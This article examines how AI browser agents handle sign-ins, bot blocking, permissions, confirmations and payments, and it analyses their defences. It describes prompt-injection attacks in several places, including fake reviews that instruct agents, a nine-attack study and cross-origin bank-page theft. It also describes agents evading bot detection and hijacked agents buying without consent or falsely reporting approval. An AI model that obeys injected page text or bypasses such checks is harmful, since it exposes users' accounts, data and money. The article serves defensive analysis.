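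In July 2026, a task in OpenAI's cloud browser stopped if a website required a sign-in, according to an earlier version of OpenAI's instructions. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* reports that OpenAI added a form on 25 August through which users can sign in. This changed the browser from isolated to semi-stateful, because it can now keep users signed in. It is more useful for shopping as a result, but it also holds sign-ins that an attacker could steal.

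MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* reports mixed results from an early independent trial. The reviewer couldn't get the feature to work at all in Safari on a Mac but had better luck on an iPhone. Some websites refused the sign-in, and the screen for taking over was sometimes frozen. When signing in on the phone succeeded, the reviewer could use the same accounts from the Mac without signing in again, because both devices were controlling one browser at OpenAI that held the session.

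### Gemini Spark's choice of browser

Gemini Spark, Google's agent for long and scheduled tasks, can switch browsers during a task. It originally had only a remote browser. Google connected it to desktop Chrome on 30 July 2026, which let it use the person's signed-in accounts and saved passwords, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini Spark can now use Chrome to auto browse*.

To use the local browser, the person has to keep the device and Chrome awake. If they close the device or it becomes unavailable before the task is finished, Spark might continue in a remote browser, according to Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*. The remote browser is new, not a copy of the person's Chrome. Pressing Stop in Chrome may also move the task to a remote browser, which a later section covers.

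Switching from the user's browser to a remote one can change the result of a price comparison. Suppose Spark has checked two shops in the user's Chrome, where the first shop recognized the customer and showed a members' price. The user then closes the laptop, and Spark checks the other two shops in a remote browser, where they don't recognize the customer. The comparison now mixes prices for a known customer with prices for an anonymous one. If a shop requires a sign-in, the task stops until the user takes over, which is inconvenient but obvious. The error is harder to notice if a shop just shows anonymous visitors a higher price.

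Google asks for confirmation before every browsing task, but its instructions don't include a second confirmation when the browser changes. Under Anthropic's instructions, if the preferred browser isn't available, Claude tells the user and continues in the other one, but it asks first if the user requested a specific browser. Anthropic's design seems better because the choice of browser determines which accounts the agent can use.

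### The two locations compared

| | Local browser | Remote browser |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts the agent can reach | In the user's own browser, every signed-in account; in a separate one, accounts added by sign-in or import | Accounts the user has signed in to there, or whose cookies the user has copied there |
| What the user can see live | The page itself, if its window or tab is in view | Progress messages, and in some products the remote screen |
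| Work with the laptop closed | Stops, or moves to a remote browser | Continues until it needs the user |
| What a hijacked agent could damage | Signed-in accounts and, in some set-ups, files on the device | Signed-in accounts and data on the remote computer |
| Who holds the session afterwards | The user's device | The provider, until the session expires or someone deletes it |
| How readily sites block it | Often less readily, but agents differ | Often more readily, especially from data-center addresses |

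If an agent looks for the phone from the previous section in the user's own Chrome, Shop A may recognize the customer and apply a discount. Shop C may already have the address and show the €14.90 delivery charge on the product page. When the agent adds the phone to the basket, the user will see it there on their next visit. The user can watch all this as it happens.

The laptop has to stay open while the agent works, but this is a small burden, since GPT-5.4 took under three minutes on average for the WebMall tasks. Running the browser remotely would matter much more if the user asked the agent to check the price every morning for a month.

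The main drawback of the local browser is that it is signed in to the user's other accounts. Suppose the page at shop D contains a fake customer review with instructions for agents. If the agent follows them, it could use the user's email and their account at any shop that has their card.

An agent in a new remote browser starts without any of these accounts, so it sees the public prices. It may also appear to be in the wrong country. In tests described later in this section, two cloud agents often used home internet connections in the United States. A European shop could show such a visitor prices in another currency or refuse to quote for delivery.

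A shop might also block the remote browser and so drop out of the comparison. Shops commonly use a cookie to keep track of a guest's basket, so if the agent adds a phone to the basket without signing in, the phone will be there only in the remote browser. A user who then opens shop A on the laptop will find an empty basket. Signing in to the shop in the remote browser would usually solve this, but would leave a signed-in session there.

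### Which browsers websites block

OpenAI warns that a website may refuse its cloud browser even if the same site works normally in the user's own browser. The best source of measurements on such blocking is *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026). In January and February 2026, the researchers sent six web agents and several simpler bots to test sites they had built. One site had no defenses, and the other nine each had a different defense or combination of defenses. Most of the agents had to fill in and submit a short form to succeed.

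Only OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome got past every defense, and both used a browser on the researchers' own machines. Claude for Chrome succeeded with the model Sonnet 4.5 but failed a captcha with Opus 4.5. ChatGPT agent, whose browser ran in OpenAI's cloud, solved that captcha but got stuck when Turnstile, an automatic check from the web security company Cloudflare, never finished verifying it.

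The results so far fit the common view that sites block remote browsers more, but Crawl4AI, which also ran locally, failed the captcha, Cloudflare's bot blocking and both combinations of defenses. Browser Use allows the cleanest comparison because the researchers ran it with Sonnet 4.5 both locally and in the cloud. It passed and failed the same defenses in both places.

Whether a site blocks a browser may depend more on the IP address it connects from than on where it runs. In its ordinary cloud mode, Browser Use sent its traffic through residential connections, and only 2% of its addresses looked like those of a data center, compared with 88% for ChatGPT agent. In Browser Use's "stealth" mode, which is meant to make it harder to detect, 98% of its addresses looked like a data center's. Google's reCAPTCHA and Cloudflare's bot blocking both stopped it in stealth mode, though they had let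 the ordinary cloud mode through with Sonnet 4.5. Stealth mode may change other things too, so the addresses may not be the only cause.

Fayolle and colleagues conclude that cloud agents are generally easier to detect, and their evidence for this is stronger than the evidence on blocking. Using only information about the network connection, their classifier identified every cloud agent correctly but confused local agents with each other. However, many sites in these tests detected an agent and still let it in.

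The local agents may also have had an advantage that other users lack, because the researchers worked from university addresses. The researchers believe the good reputation of these addresses helped even crude bots get past one of Cloudflare's defenses. The test sites weren't shops, and a shop that pays for stronger protection could block agents that got through in these tests.

Agents that identify themselves are even easier to block. *FP-Agent* (2026) tested Cloudflare's free controls and found that they fully blocked the agent Manus, while six other agents completed their tasks. Manus is on Cloudflare's list of verified bots, so Cloudflare probably recognized it because it identified itself. OpenAI's cloud browser also identifies itself, by signing its requests, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*. A shop can use the signature to admit or block the browser.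 At present, a remote agent that identifies itself may therefore have more trouble using sites than one that passes for a person, which would discourage providers from identifying their agents.

### What a hijacked agent can reach

An attacker who hijacks an agent gains some use of whatever its browser can reach. Shapira and colleagues built a travel website and posted comments that looked like helpful notes to visitors, such as a claim that the page was out of date and a newer version was available elsewhere. They then gave agents harmless tasks, such as summarizing the page. From this work they described nine types of attack and listed which arrangements each could affect.

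| Attack | User's own browser | Separate local browser | Remote, sign-ins kept | Remote, no sign-ins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on the camera or microphone | Yes | No | No | No |
| Send out local files | If the user allows file access | Yes | No | No |
| Extract private data | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Steal credentials or take over an account | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Post, buy or send as the user | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
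| Abandon the task | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Repeat a step endlessly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Go to a site the attacker chose | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report false information | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An agent in the user's own browser is vulnerable to all nine attacks, while a remote one without sign-ins is vulnerable to four. By this count, OpenAI raised the number from four to seven when it added sign-in to its cloud browser. The count doesn't measure severity, and stealing the password to someone's email is far worse than making an agent reload a page until it crashes.

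The table is based mostly on what each arrangement gives access to. The researchers demonstrated fewer combinations. They got Do Browser, an extension, to join a video call with the camera on and to post a false confession of theft on a test account. They got Browser Use, running locally, to send a file from the computer to an outside server. Operator, which ran remotely, posted an embarrassing comment under the user's login and summarized facts about New York instead of the page it had open.

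In repeated trials with Browser Use, the attacks succeeded 80% to 100% of the time. Those trials used models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the rates are weak evidence about agents in late 2026. They also don't show whether the browser's location makes the same model easier to fool. There is no obvious reason it would, since the model reads the same malicious comment either way. The location mainly affects what happens after the model is fooled.

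Having many accounts in one browser is dangerous partly because agents carry information between them. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, found that existing agents, both when under attack and in ordinary use, frequently moved data between sites in ways that the browser's same-origin policy would block a script from doing.

The essay on nine products describes a University of Washington study of one such route. A malicious page can display a bank's page inside itself. An agent that sees the whole rendered screen can read both, and the attacker can use text on the malicious page to instruct the agent to copy the bank page's contents into a form. Four of the seven browsers in the study met the conditions for the attack, and the researchers carried it out in full against OpenAI's Atlas, which has since been discontinued. The browser must be signed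 in to the bank for the attack to work, since a browser that has never visited the bank would have no balance to display.

### Sessions that stay on the provider's computers

After a user signs in to a shop through OpenAI's cloud browser, later tasks can use the session until it expires or the user clears it. Google also saves its remote browser's cookies for future tasks, though it may delete them automatically, and it deletes them when the user turns Spark off. Notebookcheck points out that anyone who holds such a cookie can skip both the password and the second factor.

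Clearing the cookies in the provider's settings signs the remote browser out, but it may not end the session on the shop's side. If a thief has already copied the cookie, the copy could keep working until the shop cancels it. Some sites let a customer sign out of all devices at once, which is safer after a suspected theft.

Local browsers keep sessions too. If a person signs in to an account in Cowork's built-in browser, Claude can use it in later tasks on that computer. But the person can lock, turn off or erase their own computer, whereas they depend on the provider to protect and delete a remote session.

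Whether it is safer to store login sessions locally or remotely may depend on the attack. If a malicious web page hijacks one agent, a local extension may well be worse, since it can have dozens of signed-in accounts within reach while a remote browser may have two. If someone breaks into the provider, remote storage is worse, because one intrusion could expose many customers' sessions. The essay argues that local storage is safer, but it compares a hijacked local agent, which can reach only the sessions on one device, with a cloud breach, which could expose much more. None of the studies above measured how often either event happens. A remote browser is isolated from the user's laptop, but the agents using it may not be isolated from one another. According to the essay, all the agents on one person's Grok Bot account share a single cloud computer and its logins.

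### Whether anyone is watching

Companies present visibility as a benefit of local browsers. Microsoft, as quoted in the essay, describes its agent in the Edge browser as running locally, "ensuring full visibility and control." Running locally makes the agent easy to watch, but it can't ensure that the user watches, and the agent may be working in a tab behind the one the user is reading. In Chrome, an icon marks the tab the agent is using, and a notification appears when the agent needs the user, according to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*. Neither would alert the user if the agent misread a price.

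The companies also advise users both to watch the agent and to leave it to work. Google calls monitoring the most important protection when using the agent in Chrome. Anthropic suggests its built-in browser for people who want to hand off the web part of a task and keep working, but advises them to watch closely when a task has real consequences. Both recommendations are sensible, but users may not know beforehand which tasks will have consequences.

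Users can view a remote browser and take control of it. Spark's users can do this from the task's panel, and OpenAI provides a link for taking over its cloud browser. But users have to decide to look, and they use a remote browser mainly so they can do something else. Google warns that users may be unable to stop an unintended action if a scheduled task runs while they are offline.

Telling the agent that nobody will be watching can make it more likely to act without asking. Shapira and colleagues found it much harder to make Operator post a comment without asking when the user requested only a summary than when the user added that they would be away for coffee and that the agent should handle everything. This result comes from one product in 2025. The effect came from the wording of the request, so it could also occur with a local browser, but people are probably more likely to write such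 a request when they are about to close the laptop.

An agent comparing public prices doesn't need any of the user's accounts. A remote browser with no sign-ins would protect the accounts and the files on the laptop, and the user could open the recommended shop in their own browser to buy the phone. They would give up members' discounts, and the comparison might leave out a shop that blocks the agent. They would still have to check the price, because a false review can mislead even an agent with no access to their accounts or files.

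## Limits set before the agent starts

A user, provider or employer can set limits before a task starts. Software enforces some of these limits by blocking forbidden actions, whatever the model outputs. Others exist only in the model's instructions or training. The model usually follows them, but a prompt injection might override them.

It can be hard to tell from a product's output which kind of limit it has. The University of Washington study mentioned above, *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026), tested seven products in January and February 2026 by asking their agents about specially built pages. When a user clicks the summary button in Firefox, the browser sends the model only the text of the main page, without any pages embedded in it. No prompt can get the model to repeat text it never received. ChatGPT's ordinary mode in Atlas also left embedded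 pages out of its summaries, but it had sometimes included them in early trials, so the researchers suspected that only the model's behavior kept them out.

### Permission to open a site

OpenAI's cloud browser has three settings for site access. With "Always ask", the user reviews every request to open a website. With "Auto approve", ChatGPT examines the web address and asks only if the address seems unsafe. "Always allow" opens every site, and OpenAI advises against it. The user can also allow or block particular sites, and those choices override the general setting. By default, ChatGPT asks before opening a new site, so comparing four shops could mean four requests, or none if the user has already allowed their sites.

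Checking the address may catch a misspelled imitation of a shop, but it wouldn't catch the fake review on shop D's page, because shop D is a real shop. It's also unclear from OpenAI's instructions whether a separate program blocks the browser until the user agrees, or whether OpenAI has instructed the model to get the user's agreement first. Blocking a site is much safer if a separate program does it, since a hijacked model couldn't ignore the block.

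According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, a user of the Chrome extension who has chosen to approve actions by hand can answer a request with "Allow all for this website", "Allow this time only" or "Deny". Permission for all of shop A's website could cover both searching for a phone and changing the delivery address on the account, so Claude still asks before it downloads a file, enters potentially sensitive information or grants an authorization. These exceptions are harder to enforce than a list of sites, because recognizing sensitive text is harder than comparing two web addresses, which a simple program can do.

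Permission for one site may also extend to content from another. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Claude would run its own code inside an embedded page from a different origin when they asked it to. An ordinary script on the outer page couldn't do this.

An employer's administrator can set stricter limits by giving Claude an allowlist of permitted sites or a blocklist of forbidden ones. The same lists apply to the Chrome extension and the browser built into Anthropic's desktop app. If an employee types a blocked address into the built-in browser, the page still loads, but the software shows a banner and disables Claude's tools on that page, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome admin controls*. Claude therefore can't act on the page, even if it has been persuaded to try.

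Anthropic recommends starting with a restrictive allowlist and expanding it. An allowlist is safer than a blocklist because the administrator only has to name the sites the agent needs, not foresee every dangerous one. If the list contains only four shops, the agent can't open the user's email or an attacker's page on another site, but it also can't find a better price at a fifth shop.

Chrome has similar policies for its own agent, auto browse. Google's *Gemini in Chrome* lists one for allowed addresses and one for blocked addresses. Individual users get more limited protection. The agent needs their confirmation before it goes to certain sensitive sites, such as banks (Parker, 2025, *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*). The browser identifies these sites from a fixed list rather than using a model. The code of Chromium (2025), the open-source project on which Chrome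 is built, also lets Google block these visits outright, but by default the browser asks the user. Chromium also checks whether a page is on a block list for agents, and it refuses the page if it can't complete the check.

Employers' existing access rules also apply to agents. In the business version of Chrome, for example, an agent can't see data that the employee using it isn't authorized to see (Berschadski, 2026, *Future Mode Part 2*). But most tasks need far less access than the employee has. An agent looking for a cheap phone for a payroll manager doesn't need to see the payroll.

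### Chrome's Agent Origin Sets

A fixed list of sites works poorly for an agent that does varied tasks, such as comparing phones and booking a dentist. Google's Agent Origin Sets design, which Parker of Chrome's security team described in December 2025, creates a separate list for each task.

The browser keeps a set $R$ of read-only origins, where the agent may read content but not click or type, and a set $W$ of read-writable origins, where it may do all three. Information can therefore enter the task from $R \cup W$ but can leave it only through $W$.

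The planner, the model that reads pages and chooses actions, proposes which origins to use. A separate gating function decides whether each one is relevant to the user's task. The gating function receives no page content, so text on a page can't influence it directly. Chrome then passes the planner only material from the approved origins. If a shop's page contains an advertisement embedded from an unapproved origin, the browser leaves the advertisement out.

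When the planner tries to go to a new origin, a variant of the User Alignment Critic (a second model, covered in a later section) checks that the origin is relevant before Chrome adds it to the set and starts loading the page. The same check applies if a page sends the browser to a new origin by itself. If the planner wrote the URL, Chrome also applies a fixed rule that the URL must be a known, public one, because a URL can carry data. Opening `shop-d.example/?note=12-Station-Road` would send shop D the user's street address, even though the agent typed nothing into the page.

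For the phone comparison, the sets might look like this:

| Origin | Set | Read | Click and type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shops A to D | Read-writable | Yes | Yes |
| A site with phone reviews | Read-only | Yes | No |
| Advertisements embedded in the shops' pages | Neither | No | No |
| The user's email and bank | Neither | No | No |

The shops have to be writable because the agent uses their search boxes and fills a basket. It only needs to read the review site, for instance to check that the S24 and the S24 Plus are different phones. But if a cookie banner covers the review, the agent can't close it unless the review site is also writable. A shop may also need more than one entry in the writable set, because `www.shop-a.example` and `checkout.shop-a.example` are different origins.

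Suppose the fake review at shop D contains an instruction to look up the user's bank balance and type it into shop D's search box. The planner may follow the instruction and propose the bank's site, but the gating function should reject the site as irrelevant to comparing phones. The sets don't prevent the same attack on the delivery address displayed at shop A, because the task requires the agent to read shop A and type into shop D. They also don't restrict what the agent does within a writable origin, where it may order a phone as well as search for one.

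The design also makes an exception for pages the user explicitly shares with the agent. If someone shares their email tab so that the agent can find a discount code, the content of that tab becomes part of the task.

A model selects what belongs in the sets that the browser enforces. Roesner and Kohlbrenner say it is unclear how Google determines relevance and how well the decision withstands malicious input. An attacker who hijacks the planner could still try to mislead the gating function indirectly, for example by having the planner propose the user's email as the place to find a voucher for shop A.

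Google released only part of the design at first. The initial version tracked only the read-writable set, according to Parker, who expected Google to adjust the system after seeing how it affected real tasks. Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests fit this account. They found that early in 2026, Gemini in Chrome still read pages embedded from other origins. The full design would have hidden any that were irrelevant to the task.

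Google doesn't appear to have announced the read-only set since then. In April 2026, Bawa (2026) wrote in *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security* that the team was tuning its defenses for agents based on real use. Berschadski wrote in August that the browser limits the agent to relevant origins, but did not distinguish between reading and acting. In the published code, the record that Chromium attaches to a task has a field for added writable origins but none for read-only ones.

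The code also suggests that the check on new origins may not always run, because the step that confirms each new origin is off by default, although general control of navigation between origins is on. When the step is on, either a server or the user confirms the origin, according to comments in Chromium. Another option removes embedded content from other sites from the agent's screenshots, which would partly limit what it reads, but it is part of a screenshot method that is also off by default. Google can change these settings without rewriting the code, so a particular user's settings may differ from the defaults. Still, the evidence as a whole suggests that Chrome controls where its agent acts more firmly than what it reads.

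### Passwords and signed-in accounts

Products hide the password from the model in different ways. In OpenAI's cloud browser, the username and password go straight from the sign-in form to the remote browser, and the model can't see them. Before the form appears, a second model checks the request for signs of phishing, an attempt to collect passwords under false pretenses. The user can also inspect the address and the live page.

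Claude can request a login from the password manager 1Password, as Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* explains. The user approves each request with biometrics, such as a fingerprint, and 1Password fills in the login without showing Claude the password or the one-time code. The feature is in beta on Macs, and organizations have to switch it on. Chrome asks the user to confirm before its agent signs in through Google Password Manager, and the model has no direct access to the stored passwords.

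These protections keep the password away from the model, so they work even if the model doesn't follow instructions. Masking a password with dots on the screen isn't enough to hide it from the model. Roesner and Kohlbrenner typed text into password fields and found that Claude for Chrome and the agent in Atlas could both read it, probably from the page's underlying structure. They didn't test the 1Password feature, which presumably has to stop Claude from reading the field after 1Password fills it in.

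Hiding the password from the agent prevents an attacker from tricking the agent into revealing it, which is especially useful if the user reuses it on other sites. It does little to limit an agent that is already signed in, because the agent acts through the session and doesn't need the password. All the agents in Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests could work with pages as the signed-in user saw them, though in Atlas the user first had to switch the agent to its logged-in mode.

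Some shops ask for the password again before a customer changes the account's email address or sees the full card details. Hiding the password from the agent limits it at those points, as long as the password manager doesn't fill it in without asking. For the rest of the account, the user has to reduce what the session allows, for example by removing the stored card before the task or using a separate account with no card or order history. Both measures work regardless of how the agent behaves.

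### Hiding personal data from the agent

When a user is signed in, a shop's page often shows their name, address and part of their card number, none of which the agent needs to compare prices. *PrivWeb* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested a way to remove such details before the agent receives the page. The researchers began by interviewing 15 people who used agents. Some already tried to protect themselves with private browsing windows or made-up data, but many had no clear idea what the agents collected.

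PrivWeb is an add-on that sits between the browser and the agent. Whenever the agent requests a page, PrivWeb extracts the text, and Qwen3-8B, a small language model running on the user's computer, marks the personal details. PrivWeb deletes these details from the text or screenshot the agent receives and highlights them on the user's screen for about three seconds. It withholds most kinds of details without interrupting, and the user can release them from a side panel. For financial information, identity numbers, online identities and email addresses, it pauses the agent until the user chooses "Allow" or "Deny".

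Hiding personal details from the agent should interfere little with a price comparison. Shop C has the customer's address from the session, so it can show the €14.90 delivery charge even if the agent can't read the address. If the agent had to type the address into a form, the user would need to release it. But PrivWeb limits only what the agent reads, so an agent that can't see the card number can still click "Place order" and charge the card.

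The agent can't leak a detail that PrivWeb has deleted, but PrivWeb can delete only what the small model finds. Zhang and colleagues tested the model on 2,189 personal details from 107 recorded sessions, and its average accuracy was 75.4%. It scored 100% on addresses and financial information, though the researchers say only that each category had at least ten examples. Accuracy was lower for the other three kinds of detail that are supposed to trigger a pause, at 86% for email addresses, 73% for identity numbers and 71% for online identities. When the model misses one of these details, the agent receives it without the user being asked.

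GPT-4o did better, at 82.1%, but using it would mean sending the unedited page to another company's servers, which defeats the purpose. Qwen3-8B is also slow, averaging 6.4 seconds per page. Scanning at every step would add about two and a half minutes per task for GPT-5.4 with a notepad in the WebMall tests, nearly doubling its time. A faster computer or a newer small model could reduce the delay.

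Zhang and colleagues then had 14 people each complete six tasks using three versions of the add-on. One was the full PrivWeb, one highlighted personal details without letting the user withhold them, and one did neither. Participants rated the full version above the version with neither feature on all three questions about privacy, and above the highlighting-only version on two of them. Thirteen of the 14 said they preferred the full version for their own use.

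Those are ratings of how protected people felt, and the study didn't measure how much data the agents obtained in each version. Ratings of general usability and willingness to use the tool didn't differ significantly. More surprisingly, neither did ratings of perceived control (p = 0.06), although control over the agent's access was the main thing PrivWeb added. With only 14 people, the study could easily have missed a real difference. For the same reason, it can't establish that PrivWeb requires no extra mental effort, which Zhang and colleagues infer from workload ratings that didn't differ significantly.

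The highlighting-only version frustrated people more than the full one did. One participant said of being warned without being able to intervene, "It's almost better not to tell me anything at all." In the full version, users could click on a detail that the model had missed and hide it, but they rarely, if ever, did so. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people found constant monitoring tiring and assumed that the agent might need the information.

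### Forbidden actions and approved plans

Anthropic bars Claude from some actions in Chrome regardless of the user's permissions. These include making purchases or financial trades, creating accounts, permanently deleting files or messages, modifying system files and downloading files from untrusted sources. The ban on creating accounts would stop an agent from signing up at a shop just to see the members' discount.

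Some of these bans would be fairly easy to build into software. For example, a browser can block downloads from sites that aren't on an approved list. Deletion is harder to block because a program would have to recognize the relevant button on every website, including those that label it "Clean up" or show only a picture of a bin. No simple rule could enforce the ban on "completing instructions from emails or web content". Ordinary pages are full of instructions that the agent should follow, such as "Choose a storage size to continue", so this ban amounts to a promise that Claude will resist prompt injection.

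In at least one setting, the bans probably depend on the model itself. According to Anthropic, nothing automatically checks Claude's actions when the user selects "Skip all approvals", yet the list of forbidden actions still applies. Claude refused to follow instructions that Roesner and Kohlbrenner placed on a page. They attribute the refusal to the model's training and warn that their attempt was simple, so a more sophisticated attack might have succeeded.

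A user can also narrow the task by approving a plan. In the older of the extension's two side panels, Claude first proposes a plan if the user has chosen to approve actions by hand. The plan names the websites Claude will visit and the approach it will take, and the user can approve it or ask for changes. After approval, Claude works independently within the plan but still asks before sensitive actions such as downloading a file. The newer panel has no plan. Claude may ask a question or two and then requests permission for each action as it comes up. Max and Team subscribers now get the newer panel unless they switch back, so fewer people will see a plan.

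Anthropic states that Claude will use only the websites in the plan and won't depart from the plan without permission. The first promise is easy to check, because the list of sites means the same thing at the end of the task as at the start. If a shop in the plan now sells its phones on a marketplace at another address, Claude has to ask before going there.

It is harder to hold Claude to a plan approved in advance, because the user approves it before anyone has opened the pages, and its wording may not cover what is on them. Suppose the user approves this plan: "Search shops A to D for the Galaxy S24 Plus, compare the prices and put the cheapest one in the basket." If the cheapest listing is a refurbished phone at shop B, an agent that adds it to the basket has followed the plan exactly, even though the user originally asked for a new phone. The agent could also follow the plan and leave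 out shop C's delivery charge.

If Claude read the plan more strictly and treated every surprise as a departure from it, it would stop for each sold-out product and pop-up banner, and the user would gain little from having approved the plan.

It helps if the user approves conditions on the result as well as a list of steps. For example, the user could require a new phone with 256 GB of storage for no more than €700 including delivery, and ask the agent to report back without filling a basket if no shop qualifies. These conditions still apply if a shop has closed or changed its layout. A program could also check the total against the limit, if it reads the price correctly. Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system covered two sections later, lets the user edit the agent's plan before work begins, so the user can add such conditions. But few people would think to exclude refurbished phones from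 a plan until they had seen one described as "renewed".

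## Asking the user before consequential actions

In a confirmation, the agent pauses and asks the user to approve a particular action. Because the agent has already found the listing and the price by then, the user can catch a mistake that wasn't visible in the plan. For example, a user who approved a plan to buy the cheapest Galaxy S24 Plus can see at this point that the cheapest listing is for a refurbished phone. This works only if the agent stops before the right action and the user reads the request before clicking "Allow".

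### What makes an agent stop and ask

The simplest trigger is a fixed list, such as Chrome's list of sensitive sites. A program compares the web address with the list and, if it finds a match, asks the user. Nothing written on a page can change the result. But the result doesn't depend on what the agent does on a site, so the agent could order a phone from shop A without the user being asked unless shop A is on the list.

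The agent's own model can also decide when to ask. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to request confirmation before it finalizes an action that affects the outside world, such as completing a purchase or sending an email. A model can recognize an order button on a site it has never visited, even if the button has an unusual label. However, it will ask only if it understands what the button does. If it mistakes a one-click "Buy now" button for a link to the product page, it could place an order without asking the user.

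A separate classifier can examine each proposed action instead. Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, uses one to look for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

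Many products probably combine these methods, because a list of risky actions is hard to apply literally. Google aims to have auto browse ask before it sends communications, changes the user's data, schedules events or submits web forms. But searching a shop's site usually submits a web form too, so an agent that followed the list literally would ask before routine searches. Something, presumably a model, has to decide which forms need the user's approval.

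### Questions, answers and silence

OpenAI advises users of its cloud browser to check the website and intended recipient, the details of the item or reservation, any change to a price or account, and the action ChatGPT proposes before they confirm. Users can do this quickly only if the request includes those details, and a request that reads "Continue with checkout?" includes none of them.

The user can answer yes or no, and some products let one answer cover several actions. Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* describes buttons for confirming or declining each task, along with "Confirm all" and "Decline all". Claude in Chrome has an option to always allow actions on a site, which covers later actions that the user hasn't seen. A refusal is often more useful if the user can explain what is wrong, because otherwise the agent has to guess whether they objected to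 the price, the color or the shop.

If the user doesn't answer, a task in OpenAI's cloud browser pauses. This is a sensible default for anything that costs money, although an item may sell out in the meantime. The user may also answer hours later, so the agent should check the page again before acting.

### Claude in Chrome's three modes

Users of Claude in Chrome can choose how often it asks.

| Mode | When Claude asks | Who or what reviews the actions |
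|---|---|---|
| Manual | Before each action, or in the older side panel, before starting the plan and before sensitive actions | The user |
| Auto | When an automated check blocks an action and Claude needs the user's help | The automated check, and sometimes the user |
| Skip | Claude doesn't pause to ask | Nobody |

Auto is the default in the newer side panel. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that Auto would also become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. A later section covers how well the automated check works.

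The side panel keeps the user's choice for future sessions, so someone who selects Skip for one tedious task will still be in Skip the next time. Anthropic advises users to watch closely or consider returning to Manual for work that involves money, messages or important files. This is good advice, but users have to remember it before the task starts.

Anthropic's instructions for Skip are also hard to reconcile. Claude doesn't pause to ask in this mode, yet in every mode it needs explicit permission to change permission settings, grant authorizations or enter potentially sensitive information. As with the forbidden actions, Anthropic may be relying on the model itself to stop. A cautious user would assume that Claude won't ask in Skip, even before these actions.

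### Four ways to handle a payment

The safest approach is to forbid payments. Claude in Chrome is not allowed to make purchases in any mode, so a price comparison has to end with a recommendation or a filled basket. But if a company relies on training alone to enforce such a ban, the model may sometimes break it. In OpenAI's July 2025 tests, ChatGPT agent correctly refused high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts, 89% of the time. The two versions of Operator had scored 92% and 98%.

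Another approach is to let the agent do everything except the last step. Auto browse in Chrome may ask the user to take over to finalize a payment, accept terms of service or create an account. The user then presses the button on the shop's own page, where they can see the total without relying on the agent's summary. Google doesn't guarantee this handoff. It warns that the agent could complete a purchase without permission, and it holds the user responsible for the result.

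Gemini Spark, which Google renamed Tasks in October 2026, became able to make purchases on 17 November, according to *Gemini can now handle task requests for free* (Steele, 2026). *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it can pay with digital tokens that stand in for the card number, but sometimes leaves the final click to the user. Google tells users to take control of the browser and enter payment details on the shop's page, rather than type them into the conversation.

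With the third approach, the agent places the order after the user approves it. ChatGPT Wallet works this way, and so does Google's "Buy for me", although it may look like an order placed in advance. The user chooses a product, perhaps with a size and color, and sets a target price. When the price falls to the target, Google sends a notification asking the user to confirm the purchase, payment method and shipping address. Google's agent then buys the product from the shop's website, but only if the final price is no higher than the total the user confirmed. This limit partly solves the problem of approvals going out of date.

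Amazon's Auto-Buy feature uses the fourth approach, in which the user accepts the conditions beforehand and the purchase goes ahead without asking again. It can buy a product once it reaches a target price, according to Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026). The shopper consents by ticking a box labeled "Auto Buy" when setting the price, as Modern Retail's *Marketplace Briefing* explains. Amazon then checks the price every 30 minutes and orders with the shopper's default card and address. It notifies the shopper afterwards and allows 24 hours to cancel, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon Rufus price alerts*.

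A user who ignores the notification still ends up buying the phone with Auto-Buy, but not with "Buy for me". Auto-Buy requests can stay active for six months, long enough for the user to buy the phone elsewhere and forget about the request.

Advance consent is easier to defend for Auto-Buy than for a general web agent. The shopper has already chosen the exact product on Amazon's own site, so the software only has to watch the price. An agent with permission to buy the cheapest S24 Plus anywhere would also have to decide which listings count, and agents make many of their mistakes there. Even a price condition can be unclear, as in Modern Retail's example of a request to buy headphones at 30% off, which depends on which earlier price the discount refers to.

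A spending limit doesn't solve this problem. Gemini's users can set a hard cap before a purchase, according to Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026). A €700 cap would stop the agent from buying a €900 phone by mistake, but not from buying the €559 refurbished phone at shop B.

### Shopify's checkout tools

Shopify's checkout tools for browser agents, announced on 28 September 2026, use the third approach. An agent can enter a discount code or change the address or shipping method before the shopper approves the order. Shops didn't have to switch anything on, according to News Wire's *Shopify lets AI agents place orders, NZ stores switched on* (2026).

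Shopify's *Web MCP tools* describes two functions an agent can call during checkout: `update_checkout`, which replaces details such as the address or payment method, and `complete_checkout`, which places the order after the buyer confirms it. Because only `complete_checkout` places an order, a program can tell when the agent is about to buy something without interpreting button labels. If a checkout page doesn't offer these functions, the agent should hand the checkout over to the buyer.

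However, the ordinary payment button may still be on the page. Shopify tells agents not to bypass a tool by operating the page's controls themselves, but a hijacked agent could ignore that instruction. The confirmation also has to come directly from the buyer, because a hijacked agent could falsely report that the buyer agreed.

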